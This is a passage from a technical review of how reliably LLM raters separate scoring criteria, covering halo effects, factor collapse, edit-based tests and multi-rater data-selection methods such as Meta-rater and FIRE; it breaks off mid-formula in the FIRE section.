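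The cross-loading ratio comes from factor analysis, which describes several scores in terms of fewer underlying factors. A loading is the strength of a score's relation to a factor. The ratio divides a criterion's loading on its intended factor by its largest loading on any other, and Feuer and colleagues treat 1.5 as the boundary between poor and acceptable separation. In a factor analysis from the 2024 study, correctness loads at 0.57 on a factor the researchers named accuracy and at 0.81 on a general quality factor. If accuracy is its intended factor, the ratio is 0.57/0.81, or about 0.7. Conciseness loads at 0.60 on a brevity factor and at most 0.10 in absolute value on the others, so its ratio is about 6.

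The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them:

HTMT = (mean correlation between questions scored on different criteria) / √(mean correlation within the first criterion × mean correlation within the second)

A value near 1 means that scores for different criteria agree about as well as scores for the same criterion, and the usual upper limit is 0.85. Suppose a rater scores several models on two questions, with these correlations across the models:

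| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Correctness on question 1 and on question 2 | 0.50 |
| Style on question 1 and on question 2 | 0.40 |
| Correctness and style on the same question | 0.50 |
| Correctness and style on different questions | 0.30 |

Two of the four pairings of correctness with style share a question, so the mean correlation across all four is 0.40. The ratio is 0.40/√(0.50 × 0.40) = 0.89, which is above the limit.

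With 500 questions and the same correlations, only one pairing in 500 shares a question, so the mean correlation between the criteria drops to 0.30 and the ratio to 0.67, well below the limit. Halo would appear as extra agreement between two scores for the same answer, but that agreement now barely affects the ratio. With this many questions, HTMT mainly tests whether models that do well on one criterion also do well on the other.

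The 2025 study also computes HTMT from absolute correlations. Its largest sets contain only 12 models, and across 12 models two unrelated scores have an average absolute correlation of about 0.25 by chance. If all the scores were noise, the numerator and denominator would both be about 0.25, so the ratio would be close to 1. A high HTMT here could therefore mean that the criteria overlap or that the scores are very noisy.

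### Similar criteria, unexplained verdicts

In the study's first setting, rank correlations averaged over the four raters exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse. They also found high cross-loadings for most raters. Alpha was at least 0.9 for most criteria but lower for safety with some raters. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced no usable safety score in 33% of its judgments, often writing "N/A", and the analysis counts such cases as ties. Many of the queries are about programming or other technical subjects, where there may be nothing for a safety score to measure.

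*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* warns that these levels depend on the sample as well as the rater. A low alpha for safety could come from queries that raise no safety issue, and a high alpha for correctness could come from comparing opt-125m with GPT-4.

The criterion scores often explained little of the verdict:

| Rater | Variance in the verdict explained | Unexplained |
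|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% | 87–91% |

The rater's verdict can depart from the five scores it has just written down even if those scores are nearly interchangeable in the rank correlations. Schematic adherence describes single judgments, while the rank correlations probably describe averages over hundreds of them, and averaging removes noise.

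Suppose a model's general ability accounts for 10% of the variance in every score, and the other 90% is noise that is independent across criteria and questions. Any two scores for a single answer then correlate at 0.1, and the five criteria together explain less than 4% of the variance in the verdict. Averaging over 500 questions reduces the noise variance from 0.9 to 0.0018, so the models' average scores on any two criteria correlate at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0018), or 0.98. This hypothetical rater would show factor collapse across models, even though its scores for any one answer are only weakly correlated and the criteria leave 96% of the variance in the verdict unexplained.

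DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning might be like this, but GPT-4o-mini can't quite be, because its criterion scores follow its verdicts fairly closely, answer by answer. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) attributes the unexplained variance to factors outside the rubric, which it calls implicit bias, but random error would look the same in the regression. Repeating each judgment would help separate the two. The paper runs the raters five times, but uses the results to adjust its estimate of how sensitive each rater is.

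The prompt may lower schematic adherence because it has the rater choose weights to suit each task. A rater that follows this instruction well may weight correctness heavily for code and style heavily for a poem, and a regression with one set of weights will miss some of that variation. But when correctness, completeness and style all favour the same answer, almost any weighting gives the same verdict, so varying weights would not easily explain low adherence if the criteria truly collapse on single answers.

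Missing scores accounted for less of the unexplained variance. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B failed to give readable scores in 13% to 21% of judgments, depending on the models compared, and the analysis counted these as ties. If a fifth of the judgments lost only their verdict, the explained share would fall by about a fifth, for example from 12% to 10%, so most of the unexplained variance must have another source.

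After the benchmark converts its verdicts into one rating per model, the criterion scores explain 99.8% of the variance in those ratings, or 100% when the regression includes their squares and products. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. Much of the increase has a simpler explanation. Averaging should remove random error, and a regression with five predictors fits a dozen data points fairly well even when the predictors are meaningless. The version with squares and products has 21 coefficients, more than there are models in any of the study's sets, so it would fit any one set perfectly whatever the data.

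### Compared models or single answers

The 2025 paper does not state whether its rank correlations run across models or across single answers, but the 2024 study suggests that they run across models. For that study's factor analysis, GPT-4o made 12,000 single judgments on the five criteria. The three factors are uncorrelated, so multiplying two criteria's loadings factor by factor and adding the products gives the correlation between the criteria. For correctness and completeness, this is 0.81 × 0.84 + 0.57 × 0.36 − 0.10 × 0.31 = 0.85. The full set is:

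| | Completeness | Style | Conciseness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| Completeness | | 0.90 | −0.28 | 0.15 |
| Style | | | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| Conciseness | | | | −0.03 |

None of these correlations reaches 0.93, and seven of the ten are below 0.2. Correlations between averages over many answers are much more likely to exceed 0.93 for most pairs. If the 0.93 figure was computed from such averages, it is based on about a dozen data points per rater. For one rater and 12 models, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.93 runs from about 0.76 to 0.98. The models also ranged from opt-125m to GPT-4, and almost any criterion would rank opt-125m below GPT-4.

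The single judgments are better evidence about filters, and they show that three of the five criteria largely overlap. Correctness, completeness and style correlate with one another at 0.81 to 0.90, although the rater had instructions to keep them apart. Good answers may well be correct, complete and well written at once, so these correlations could reflect real qualities of the answers as well as a halo effect in the rater. The 12,000 judgments also presumably cover about a dozen models, and differences between weak and strong models raise all three correlations. Subtracting each model's average from its scores would show how strongly the criteria correlate among answers from the same model.

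Conciseness stands apart from this cluster. Its correlation with the overall score across models is only 0.11, so the verdict hardly depended on it. A criterion with so little connection to the overall impression will look distinct whether or not it measures conciseness well. The prompt included a note that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which should have pushed the two scores together, yet they are unrelated. A filter based on the overall verdict would barely reduce long-windedness. Filtering separately on conciseness would, however, remove many of the answers with high completeness scores.

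Safety also looks independent, with all its correlations at 0.18 or below. The factors account for only 4% of its variance, which Feuer and colleagues call troubling because it suggests that safety measures something unrelated to the rest. A developer would want a safety score to be independent, provided that it measures safety. A more likely reason for the low correlations here is range restriction. If nearly every comparison on safety is a tie, the few remaining differences may be mostly noise.

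### Scoring one criterion at a time

Feuer and colleagues also had the rater judge correctness, conciseness or style alone, to check whether the 2025 results depended on scoring all five criteria in one reply. The models' scores changed greatly, but their ranking stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that scoring the criteria together did not cause the failures they had found.

The check shows only that the same models come out ahead with either procedure, as one would expect when the models differ so much in ability. Halo affects how the scores for a single answer relate to each other, and it could shrink considerably without changing the order of a dozen model averages. The check also left out completeness and safety, so it can't show whether completeness scores would still follow those for correctness and style.

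For a filter with a fixed threshold, the change in scores matters more than the stable ranking. If scoring correctness alone raises or lowers most answers' scores, a threshold chosen for the joint prompt will keep a different share of the data.

### From benchmark verdicts to training examples

Filtering fine-tuning data differs from this benchmark in several ways. An Arena-Hard-Auto score is relative to a baseline answer, so an excellent answer gets a middling score if the baseline is just as good, whereas most filters score each response on its own. A fine-tuning pool may also come from one capable model, without a gap like the one between opt-125m and GPT-4, and scores on different criteria would then correlate less strongly for that reason alone. Benchmarks also average out a rater's random error, while a filter accepts or rejects each example on one or a few scores, so the error has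 its full effect on each decision.

The correlations among GPT-4o's single judgments are therefore the most useful figures for a developer, allowing for these differences. If a pool's scores for correctness, completeness and style were correlated to the same degree, and a filter on each score kept the top half, about 37% of the examples would pass all three filters, compared with 12.5% if the scores were independent. The completeness and style filters would together remove only about a quarter of the examples that passed the correctness filter.

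The four raters in the 2025 study are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and by March 2026 Feuer and colleagues described GPT-3.5 as relatively old. Schematic adherence varied so widely among the four that none of the values is a safe estimate for a current model. But old ratings, such as GPT-4's in UltraFeedback, remain in use after newer models replace the ones that produced them.

Criteria overlapped less in a more recent benchmark. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scores AI agents on consulting tasks using five criteria, and across 210 single attempts the correlations between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, with a mean of about 0.60. The paper interprets this as two or three underlying factors, although a mean of 0.60 would also fit one strong general factor with some noise in each score. The criteria still affected which attempts passed. Three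 of them did so mainly by blocking attempts near the acceptance threshold, an effect the correlations would not have revealed.

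## Essay scoring and edited texts: do LLM raters confuse criteria more than people do?

Correlated scores from an LLM rater would be less worrying if people's scores for the same texts were just as correlated. Essay scoring is a good place to check this, because trained people have long scored essays on several criteria, and educational testers have built statistical models of how those people err. *LLM Judges as Raters*, from August 2026, applies one of these models to LLMs. The audit's hypotheses and main analyses were preregistered, meaning they were set before data collection.

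Twelve LLMs scored 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. In a single reply, each LLM scored an essay on the exam's five official competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Every LLM scored every essay three times.

### From raw correlations to halo

The average correlation between scores for pairs of competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the LLMs and was 0.64 for the essays' original human scores. These correlations overstate halo because they also reflect real differences in ability. If two competencies each correlate at 0.8 with general writing ability and share nothing else, their scores correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 without any halo.

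To remove this part, the audit uses a many-facet Rasch model, which treats each score as the outcome of several influences:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = essay quality − rater severity − competency difficulty − repetition effect − step difficulty

Here P(k) is the probability that the rater gives the k-th score on the scale, and the step difficulty reflects how hard it is to get from one score to the next. The severity term matters because the LLMs' average totals differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, although the LLMs all agreed about equally well with the human scores. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 alone lowered totals by 133 points, so a filter with a fixed threshold could keep far fewer texts after such a change.

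The fitted model predicts each LLM's score for each essay on each competency. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one, on a standardised scale. The audit's halo figure is the average correlation between an LLM's residuals on different competencies.

Suppose the model predicts 120 on all five competencies for an essay and the rater gives 160 on each, so all five residuals are positive. If the rater keeps departing from the predictions in the same direction across competencies, the residuals correlate and the halo figure rises. If the rater instead gives 160 for language and 80 for argument, those two residuals have opposite signs, which lowers the figure.

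Controlling for ability can shrink a raw correlation a lot. If two competencies have a raw correlation of 0.70, and each correlates at 0.8 with ability, the correlation that remains is (0.70 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or 0.17. The 12 LLMs' halo figures averaged 0.26. They were between 0.15 and 0.22 for the six Claude models and Llama 4 Maverick, and between 0.38 and 0.49 for Llama 3.3, Qwen3-32B and two of Amazon's Nova models.

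This method can miss halo, and it can also show halo where there is none. An impression that all the raters share, such as a liking for long essays, becomes part of the estimate of essay quality, so the subtraction removes it. The model also allows each essay only one level of quality. If some students have good ideas but poor grammar, the competencies that depend on ideas will have correlated residuals even when the rater judges each one perfectly. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of model to ratings of news summaries. They warn that large residuals may reflect disagreement among raters, poor fit or structure that the model leaves out.

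### LLMs and people on the same essays

The registered comparison was between the LLMs' halo on the Brazilian essays and trained people's halo on two sets of English essays. The LLMs averaged 0.26 and the people 0.15, just over the registered minimum difference of 0.10. Because these figures came from different essays, languages and criteria, the audit added a check in which 11 LLMs scored the English essays on the same traits as the people. It then fitted one Rasch model per set to the LLMs' and people's scores together.

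| Essay set | LLMs, range | LLMs, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No LLM showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. This reverses the registered result, but the check came after that result was known, and the paper leaves the question unresolved.

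The people's halo estimates call for caution because they depend on which raters the model includes. When the model covered only the two people's scores, their halo was between 0.00 and 0.26. With the LLMs included, the same scores gave 0.36 to 0.59. The way the model estimates essay quality probably explains much of the change. With only two raters, each person supplies half of the estimate, so subtracting it removes part of that person's halo along with the student's ability. With 11 LLMs and two people, the estimate mostly reflects the LLMs' scores. Anything in an essay that affects the people's scores but not the LLMs' then stays in the people's residuals on every trait, where it looks like halo.

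The effect could be large. Suppose half of the variance in each of a person's trait scores comes from an accurate overall view of the essay, and this view correlates at 0.6 with the LLMs' consensus. Removing the consensus leaves 64% of the overall part, or 0.32 of the original variance, while the trait-specific part stays at 0.50. The residuals then correlate at 0.32/0.82, or 0.39, even though the person shows no halo. That is slightly more than the lowest of the four human figures in the table.

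This matters more because LLMs and people only partly agree on which texts are good. In Cong and colleagues' data, the quality estimates from 17 LLMs and eight people correlated at only 0.37 across 1,600 summaries. The correlation was 0.69 when they kept only the three human experts and the seven largest LLMs, so better raters disagree less, but they still disagree.

The essay audit therefore gives no good reason to think that LLMs show more halo than trained people, and it doesn't establish that they show less.

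When six of the cheaper LLMs rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays with a separate call for each competency, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. About half of the measured halo therefore came from giving all five scores in one reply. The rest may be halo that survives separate calls, or may come from links between the competencies that the model doesn't capture. The LLMs were limited to 100 tokens per reply, which left no room to reason before scoring, so raters that reason first may behave differently.

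### Feedback on student work

In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) report that an LLM rater separated criteria where people did not. The texts were feedback from LLM tutors on computer science assignments. The rubric had 16 dimensions, including specificity, motivational tone, advice on next steps and three types of false or contradictory content. Three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 of these, and the fine-tuned model then labelled 2,000 pieces.

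Several dimensions correlated positively in the human labels, while most pairs in the LLM's labels had correlations near zero. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to a halo effect in the human judgments. They see the LLM's separation of the dimensions as an advantage, since a comment would not score higher on accuracy just for being friendly and fluent.

The difference in sample size explains little of this. If two dimensions are unrelated, their correlation will typically differ from zero by about 0.07 in a sample of 200 and by 0.02 in a sample of 2,000. Sixteen dimensions form 120 pairs, so if none were related, about six pairs in the human sample would exceed 0.14 in absolute value by chance. A small sample makes the human correlations more scattered, but it doesn't raise them all.

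A bigger problem is that the people and the LLM labelled different feedback, and the LLM's ratings hardly varied. For the ten tutor models whose feedback it labelled, average content scores ran from 91 to 99 out of 100. At most 18% of the content ratings for the weakest tutor can have been below full marks, and at most 2% of those for GPT-4.1. Human ratings varied more. On held-out items, two other fine-tuned versions of the rater matched 67.5% of the human content ratings with no agreement beyond chance, as a rater would by giving every item the same rating. So about a third of the human ratings must have differed from the most common one.

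Correlations between ratings that hardly vary have a low maximum. If 2% of items fail on one dimension and 18% fail on another, the correlation can't exceed about 0.30, even when every item that fails on the first also fails on the second. Range restriction could thus produce much of the separation that Qian and colleagues found.

Differences between the three researchers could also raise the human correlations. After a short joint exercise, each researcher labelled a different part of the sample. If one was more generous on every dimension, the dimensions would correlate in the pooled labels even without a halo effect in the judgment of any single item. The essay audit's model includes a severity term to adjust for such differences, but plain correlations don't adjust for them. The LLM's labels all came from one rater, so differences between raters couldn't raise its correlations.

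The LLM's labels may also be noisy. Its agreement with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.32 for content, 0.46 for educational effectiveness and 0.36 for false or contradictory content. Campbell and Fiske's first requirement was that measures of the same trait agree. Without that agreement, low correlations between traits are weak evidence that a rater can tell them apart, because random labels would be uncorrelated too.

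The factor analysis adds little to the correlations. A common rule for choosing the number of factors gave four for the human labels and six for the LLM's, but Qian and colleagues extracted five from each to keep the two comparable. They applied varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to link each dimension to as few of them as possible. If one general impression lay behind all the ratings, this rotation would tend to split it across the five factors. The solution for the LLM's labels changed little when the team left out a fifth of the data, which shows that a few odd items did not cause it but doesn't rule out an artefact of the method.

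A fairer test would calculate the correlations between dimensions separately for people's ratings and the LLM's ratings of the same feedback. The held-out items would allow a small version of this test, since people and the LLM have both labelled them.

### Changing one property of a text

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in 2024 when they had GPT-3.5 score news summaries from SummEval, the human-rated collection that Cong and colleagues also used. GPT-3.5's scores for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency mostly correlated more strongly with each other than the human ratings did. Its scores for one criterion sometimes matched the human ratings of a different criterion better than the human ratings of the same one.

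This could mean that LLMs confuse criteria more than people do, or only that the human ratings were noisier. Each GPT-3.5 score was an average of 20 replies, which removes most random error, and noisier ratings correlate less with each other.

Hu and colleagues therefore took 1,000 high-quality texts and made 18 edited versions of each, using GPT-4 for 14 kinds of edit and simple rules for the other four. GPT-3.5 then scored the originals and the edited versions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria.

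One of the texts summarises a conversation in which Josh wants a tablet, can't decide on a brand and learns that a Samsung would be cheaper. An edited version says that Josh roughly knows which brand to choose, that Apple is the best and that Samsung tablets are to be avoided at all costs. This version is still grammatical, clear and easy to follow, but it contradicts the conversation, so its scores for faithfulness and non-contradiction should fall while those for grammaticality, fluency, simplicity and coherence stay the same.

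The table shows how much GPT-3.5's scores fell on average for this kind of edit and four others. The originals scored close to 5, so scores could fall by at most about 4 points.

| Edit | Target criterion | Fall on target | Fall in grammaticality | Fall in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.78 | 2.91 |
| Misspell words | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 3.65 | 1.16 |
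| Add unsupported details | Non-hallucination | 2.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Delete a sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Change the sentence order | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

When a text contained contradictions, GPT-3.5 lowered its score for grammaticality almost as much as its score for non-contradiction, although it had been instructed to disregard content and meaning when rating grammaticality. Unsupported details barely changed the scores for grammar and coherence. GPT-3.5's confusion therefore depended on the type of fault and did not affect all criteria equally.

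Misspellings may be the most troublesome case for a filter. They lowered the non-contradiction score by 1.22 points, so a filter meant to remove false content would also remove some accurate texts with bad spelling. GPT-3.5's informativeness and coherence scores also partly failed to measure what they were meant to. In the last two rows, informativeness barely dropped when a summary lost a sentence, and coherence barely dropped when the sentences were in the wrong order.

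To keep the rater from confusing criteria, Hu and colleagues wrote longer definitions, told it to consider only the stated criterion, and had it check its own scores for interference. The gains were small or inconsistent. Contradictions and grammatical errors lowered the scores even when the prompt named no criterion, which suggests that GPT-3.5 applied a default standard of quality whatever the prompt asked for. GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at keeping the others unchanged.

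In a related task, forty people judged which criteria an edit affected. With the most detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the models' results, because looking for the effect of an edit is probably easier than scoring two texts independently. The models are also old by now, so their scores are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong today.

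### When a verdict should change

The seven newer LLMs that Chen and colleagues tested on scientific claims kept 94.5% of their verdicts after irrelevant edits but missed about two thirds of relevant edits.

If a text claims that a method may improve performance in one river basin, changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim beyond the evidence. That edit should change a rater's verdict on whether the claim is justified, but putting the same claim in more formal language should not.

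Each rater graded the original and edited sentences on a scale, and the researchers used a cut-off to turn the grades into verdicts. They chose each rater's cut-off so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after irrelevant edits. Without this step, a rater whose verdicts changed at random would have looked sensitive.

| Edit to the claim | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
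|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 45% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 45% |
| Remove the stated conditions | Yes | 38% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Yes | 24% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8% |
| Use a more formal register | No | 5% |
| Change the formatting | No | 3% |

All seven LLM raters detected edits that made a claim cover more cases more often than edits that only made it more certain. If a filter for correctness behaves similarly, it will often let through responses that state a tentative finding as fact, and a model trained on them may learn to sound more certain than the evidence allows.

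The LLMs differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after 56% of the relevant edits and Llama 4 Scout after 9%. But when Haiku graded the same sentence again, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time, so some of its changes were probably random.

Clean edits are hard to make. In their work on irrelevant edits, Chen and colleagues planned to include padded sentences, but the language model that wrote them kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In the first batch, annotators judged that 67% of the length edits had changed the claim. A program that blocked such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the three annotators still disagreed too often about the padded sentences, so the researchers dropped them. The figure of 94.5% therefore includes no test of length, the cue people suspect most often. Across all the graded sentences, length and grade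 correlated at only 0.03 to 0.11, which suggests that length mattered little here.

### Edits compared with correlations

An edited text has the same topic, author and general quality as its original. If adding a factual contradiction lowers the grammar score, the drop can't be due to good writers doing well on both accuracy and grammar. It must come from the rater, as long as the edit didn't change the grammar, which people can check.

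High agreement with human labels doesn't provide the same assurance. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and short character strings. In MT-Bench, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, the best classifier picked the winner 67.4% of the time. An LLM rater could agree with many of those votes for equally superficial reasons. The HelpSteer2 ratings were harder to predict from surface features, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.07, compared with 0.30 for MT-Bench, when the classifiers saw one response at a time.

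The correlation between two scores also depends on the pool of responses, while the effect of an edit depends much less on it. Suppose a rater takes 3.7 points off the non-contradiction score and 2.8 points off the grammar score whenever a response contradicts its source, roughly as GPT-3.5 did. Otherwise the two scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. This rater confuses the two criteria to the same degree in any pool, but the scores correlate at 0.78 if 10% of the responses contain such contradictions, 0.29 if 1% do, and 0.04 if 0.1% do.

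## Combining many raters: Meta-rater, FIRE and orthogonal rules

Researchers also deal with overlapping scores statistically. They collect many raters, measure how strongly their scores correlate, and give less weight to raters that repeat what the others capture. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) learns weights for 25 scores. *FIRE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines four raters and discounts their overlap. *Rule-based Data Selection for Large Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) selects a small set of weakly correlated rules from a larger pool. The AAAI conference published a revised version, *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules*, in 2026.

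All three methods assume that different raters carry different information, so that a good combination should beat any single rater.

| Method | Raters | Data it selects | Treatment of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-rater | 25 scores | Pretraining text | Small trial models determine the weights |
| FIRE | 4 scores | Pretraining text | Correlated raters get less weight |
| Orthogonal rules | 10 of 50 rules | Web text for further training of a pretrained model | Correlated rules rarely enter the set together |

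The texts come from SlimPajama, an open corpus of 627 billion tokens that is about four-fifths general web text. The orthogonal-rules paper calls its setting fine-tuning because it starts from pretrained models, but it also trains on web text. None of the three methods selects prompt-response pairs, so their results apply only indirectly to the filters developers use for SFT.

### QuRating and DataMan

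Meta-rater and FIRE both reuse four raters from *QuRating*, an earlier project on pretraining data. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two texts had the better writing style, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value, or required more expertise. Each criterion had its own prompt and 250,000 pairs of texts. They then trained a small model to give every text a score s on each criterion, so that text B beats text A with probability 1/(1 + exp(s_A − s_B)). They had chosen the criteria partly to complement each other, and they report that GPT-3.5's judgments were "not strongly correlated between criteria".

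In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) also selected pretraining data, but they had GPT-4 score each text from 1 to 5 on 14 criteria in a single reply. Thirteen criteria are specific, such as coherence, creativity and the careful handling of sensitive topics, and the last is overall quality. All 14 scores correlate positively with each other, generally below 0.8, and the overall score correlates highly with each of the others.

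The two projects differ in several ways, so the joint prompt may not be the reason DataMan's criteria overlap more. The choice of texts also affects the correlations. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs on the data for training their rater, in which they had quadrupled the number of low-scoring documents. One of their examples of a bad document, a string of random characters, scores 5 on sensitivity and 1 on every other criterion. Documents like that raise the correlations among the other 13 criteria.

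Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 3,000 texts on QuRating's four criteria, first with one criterion per prompt and then with all four in a single prompt. GPT-4's ratings had correlations with human ratings of 0.77 to 0.86 with separate prompts and 0.32 to 0.72 with the joint prompt. The experiment measured agreement with people, so it doesn't show whether the joint prompt also made the four scores more alike.

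DataMan's 13 specific criteria were nearly interchangeable as filters. For each one, Peng and colleagues trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens selected by that criterion. The models' average scores on ten tasks ranged from 46.9 to 48.7, and 11 of the 13 were between 47.4 and 48.5. Selecting for careful handling of sensitive topics (48.3) worked about as well as selecting for varied grammar (48.5).

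These filters may not have distinguished much between texts. Sensitivity scores average between 4.6 and 5.0 in every subject area of the rater's training data, so most texts must score 5. The sensitivity filter kept only about 7% of the corpus, so its choice among the many top-scoring texts must have been random. Yet the model trained on the texts it kept beat a model trained on random texts by 3.4 points.

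Part of that gap may come from the training procedure. The task scores for DataMan's baselines match those in the QuRating paper to the decimal, so they seem to come from QuRating's models. Peng and colleagues merged the last three saved versions of each of their models, which may have improved them regardless of the training data.

DataMan's overall score allows a fairer comparison, because all five models had the same training procedure. Models trained on texts with overall scores of 1 to 5 reached 38.4, 43.4, 44.6, 47.9 and 49.1 respectively. The general impression that the criteria share therefore predicts how useful a text is for pretraining. About 84% of the corpus has an overall score of 4 or 5, so a model trained the same way on a random sample might also have reached 47 or 48, close to the results for the specific criteria.

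### Correlations among 25 scores

Zhuang and colleagues brought together 25 scores from several projects and calculated rank correlations on 200,000 SlimPajama texts.

| Type of score | Number | Examples | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | 11 | Word count, sentence count, variety of words | Above 0.85 among several of them |
| Domain similarity | 3 | Likeness to books, Wikipedia or mathematics | Above 0.95 with each other |
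| Model-based | 11 | Educational value, readability, advertising | Mostly below 0.6 with other scores |

The high correlations among the text statistics are unsurprising, since a long text has many words and many sentences. The correlations among the domain-similarity scores are more concerning, because resembling a book and resembling a mathematics text are surely different properties, but the scores for them are almost the same. Each score is the logarithm of p(text)/q(text), where p comes from a simple word model of the target domain and q from a model of the general corpus. All three domain-similarity scores share q, so a text that is improbable under q tends to score high on all of them. The logarithm is also a sum over words, so length can push all three in the same direction.

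Seven of the 11 model-based scores come from earlier projects, including QuRating's four. Zhuang and colleagues added professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. They had Llama-3.3-70B rate sample texts on these four criteria, then trained a small classifier for each to predict its ratings. They take the low correlations as evidence that the model-based scores measure distinct aspects of quality.

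Low correlations can also come from random error. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. If two scores correlate at 0.55 and each has a reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.55/0.6, or about 0.92. A trained classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so repeating the rating can't reveal its errors, but comparing its scores with those of a second, independent rater for the same construct could.

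Meta-rater's collection includes two pairs of raters with closely matching criteria. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, from another project, is meant to measure the same thing as QuRating's educational value rater. Professionalism refines QuRating's required expertise, and the two prompts use nearly the same words. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, scores within each pair should correlate more strongly than scores for different criteria. Zhuang and colleagues don't single out either pair when discussing the correlations. If the pairs also correlate below 0.6, the low correlations elsewhere are weak evidence of distinct constructs.

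### How Meta-rater learns its weights

Meta-rater finds its weights by experiment:

1. It draws a random set of 25 weights and ranks the texts by the weighted sum of their scores.
2. It trains a tiny model of 18 million parameters on the top-ranked texts and measures the model's loss on held-out text.
3. It repeats both steps, usually 256 times, and fits a regression that predicts the loss from the weights.
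4. It uses the regression to predict the loss for many new sets of weights, and averages the sets with the lowest predictions.

The trial models add less than 1% to the computation needed to pretrain a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. Scoring the corpus takes about 1.4 times as much computation as that pretraining run, though other projects can reuse the scores.

The table shows average accuracy on eight tasks for models of that size.

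| Selection of pretraining data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 43.78 |
| Best single rater (educational value) | 46.16 |
| Equal weights, 25 scores | 44.65 |
| Learned weights, 4 new scores | 46.35 |
| Learned weights, 11 model-based scores | 46.60 |
| Learned weights, all 25 scores | 47.01 |

One rater alone provided most of the improvement over random selection, and the other 24 added 0.85 points. In larger models, the advantage over random selection was 1.7 points at 3.3 billion parameters and 3.1 points at 7.2 billion.

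The learned weights are weak evidence of which scores are distinct. Equal weighting would give each of the 25 scores 4%, and 22 of the learned weights lie between 3.7% and 5.6%. The three domain-similarity scores, which are nearly copies of each other, together receive 13.3%, more than twice the weight of any other score. The method doesn't penalise overlap, because a set of weights can do equally well whether one copy has all the weight or three copies share it. Averaging many successful sets of random weights also tends to pull each weight towards an equal share, so a weight near 4% may only mean that the results from the trial models weren't enough to determine a better one.

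Low weights are hard to interpret too. Writing style received a weight of 0.05%, which Zhuang and colleagues attribute to its small effect on performance. But selecting by writing style alone scored 45.83, the fourth-best result among nine single raters and two points above random selection. Its weight may be near zero because the other scores already provide the same information.

Simple ways of combining the raters failed, which is better evidence that the raters differ. If professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness all measured the same thing, their average would contain less noise than any one of them and should select data at least as good. Instead, selecting data by the average led to an accuracy of 44.13, compared with 45.26 to 45.89 for the four separate scores. Keeping only texts that rated well on all four QuRating criteria led to 44.31, also below each criterion alone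 (45.29 to 46.16). Requiring good ratings from every rater in larger sets left too little text to train on, which would be unlikely if the raters mostly agreed.

Another possible reason for these failures is that texts that score well on every criterion are a narrow kind of text, such as encyclopaedia articles. A model trained on them would miss the variety that a single criterion lets through.

### FIRE's common scale and its discount for overlap

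FIRE puts four raters that use their scales differently onto one scale. It sorts the corpus by one rater's scores, divides it into intervals, and has GPT-4o compare texts from each interval with randomly chosen texts. GPT-4o picks the text that would be more informative for pretraining, and the share of comparisons won becomes the new score for that part of the ranking. For example, if texts near the 90th percentile for writing style win 60% of comparisons, a text at that percentile gets 0.60. A smooth curve fills in the values between intervals. FIRE repeats this procedure for the other three raters.

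The combined rating of a text is the sum over raters of

reliability × independence × aligned score

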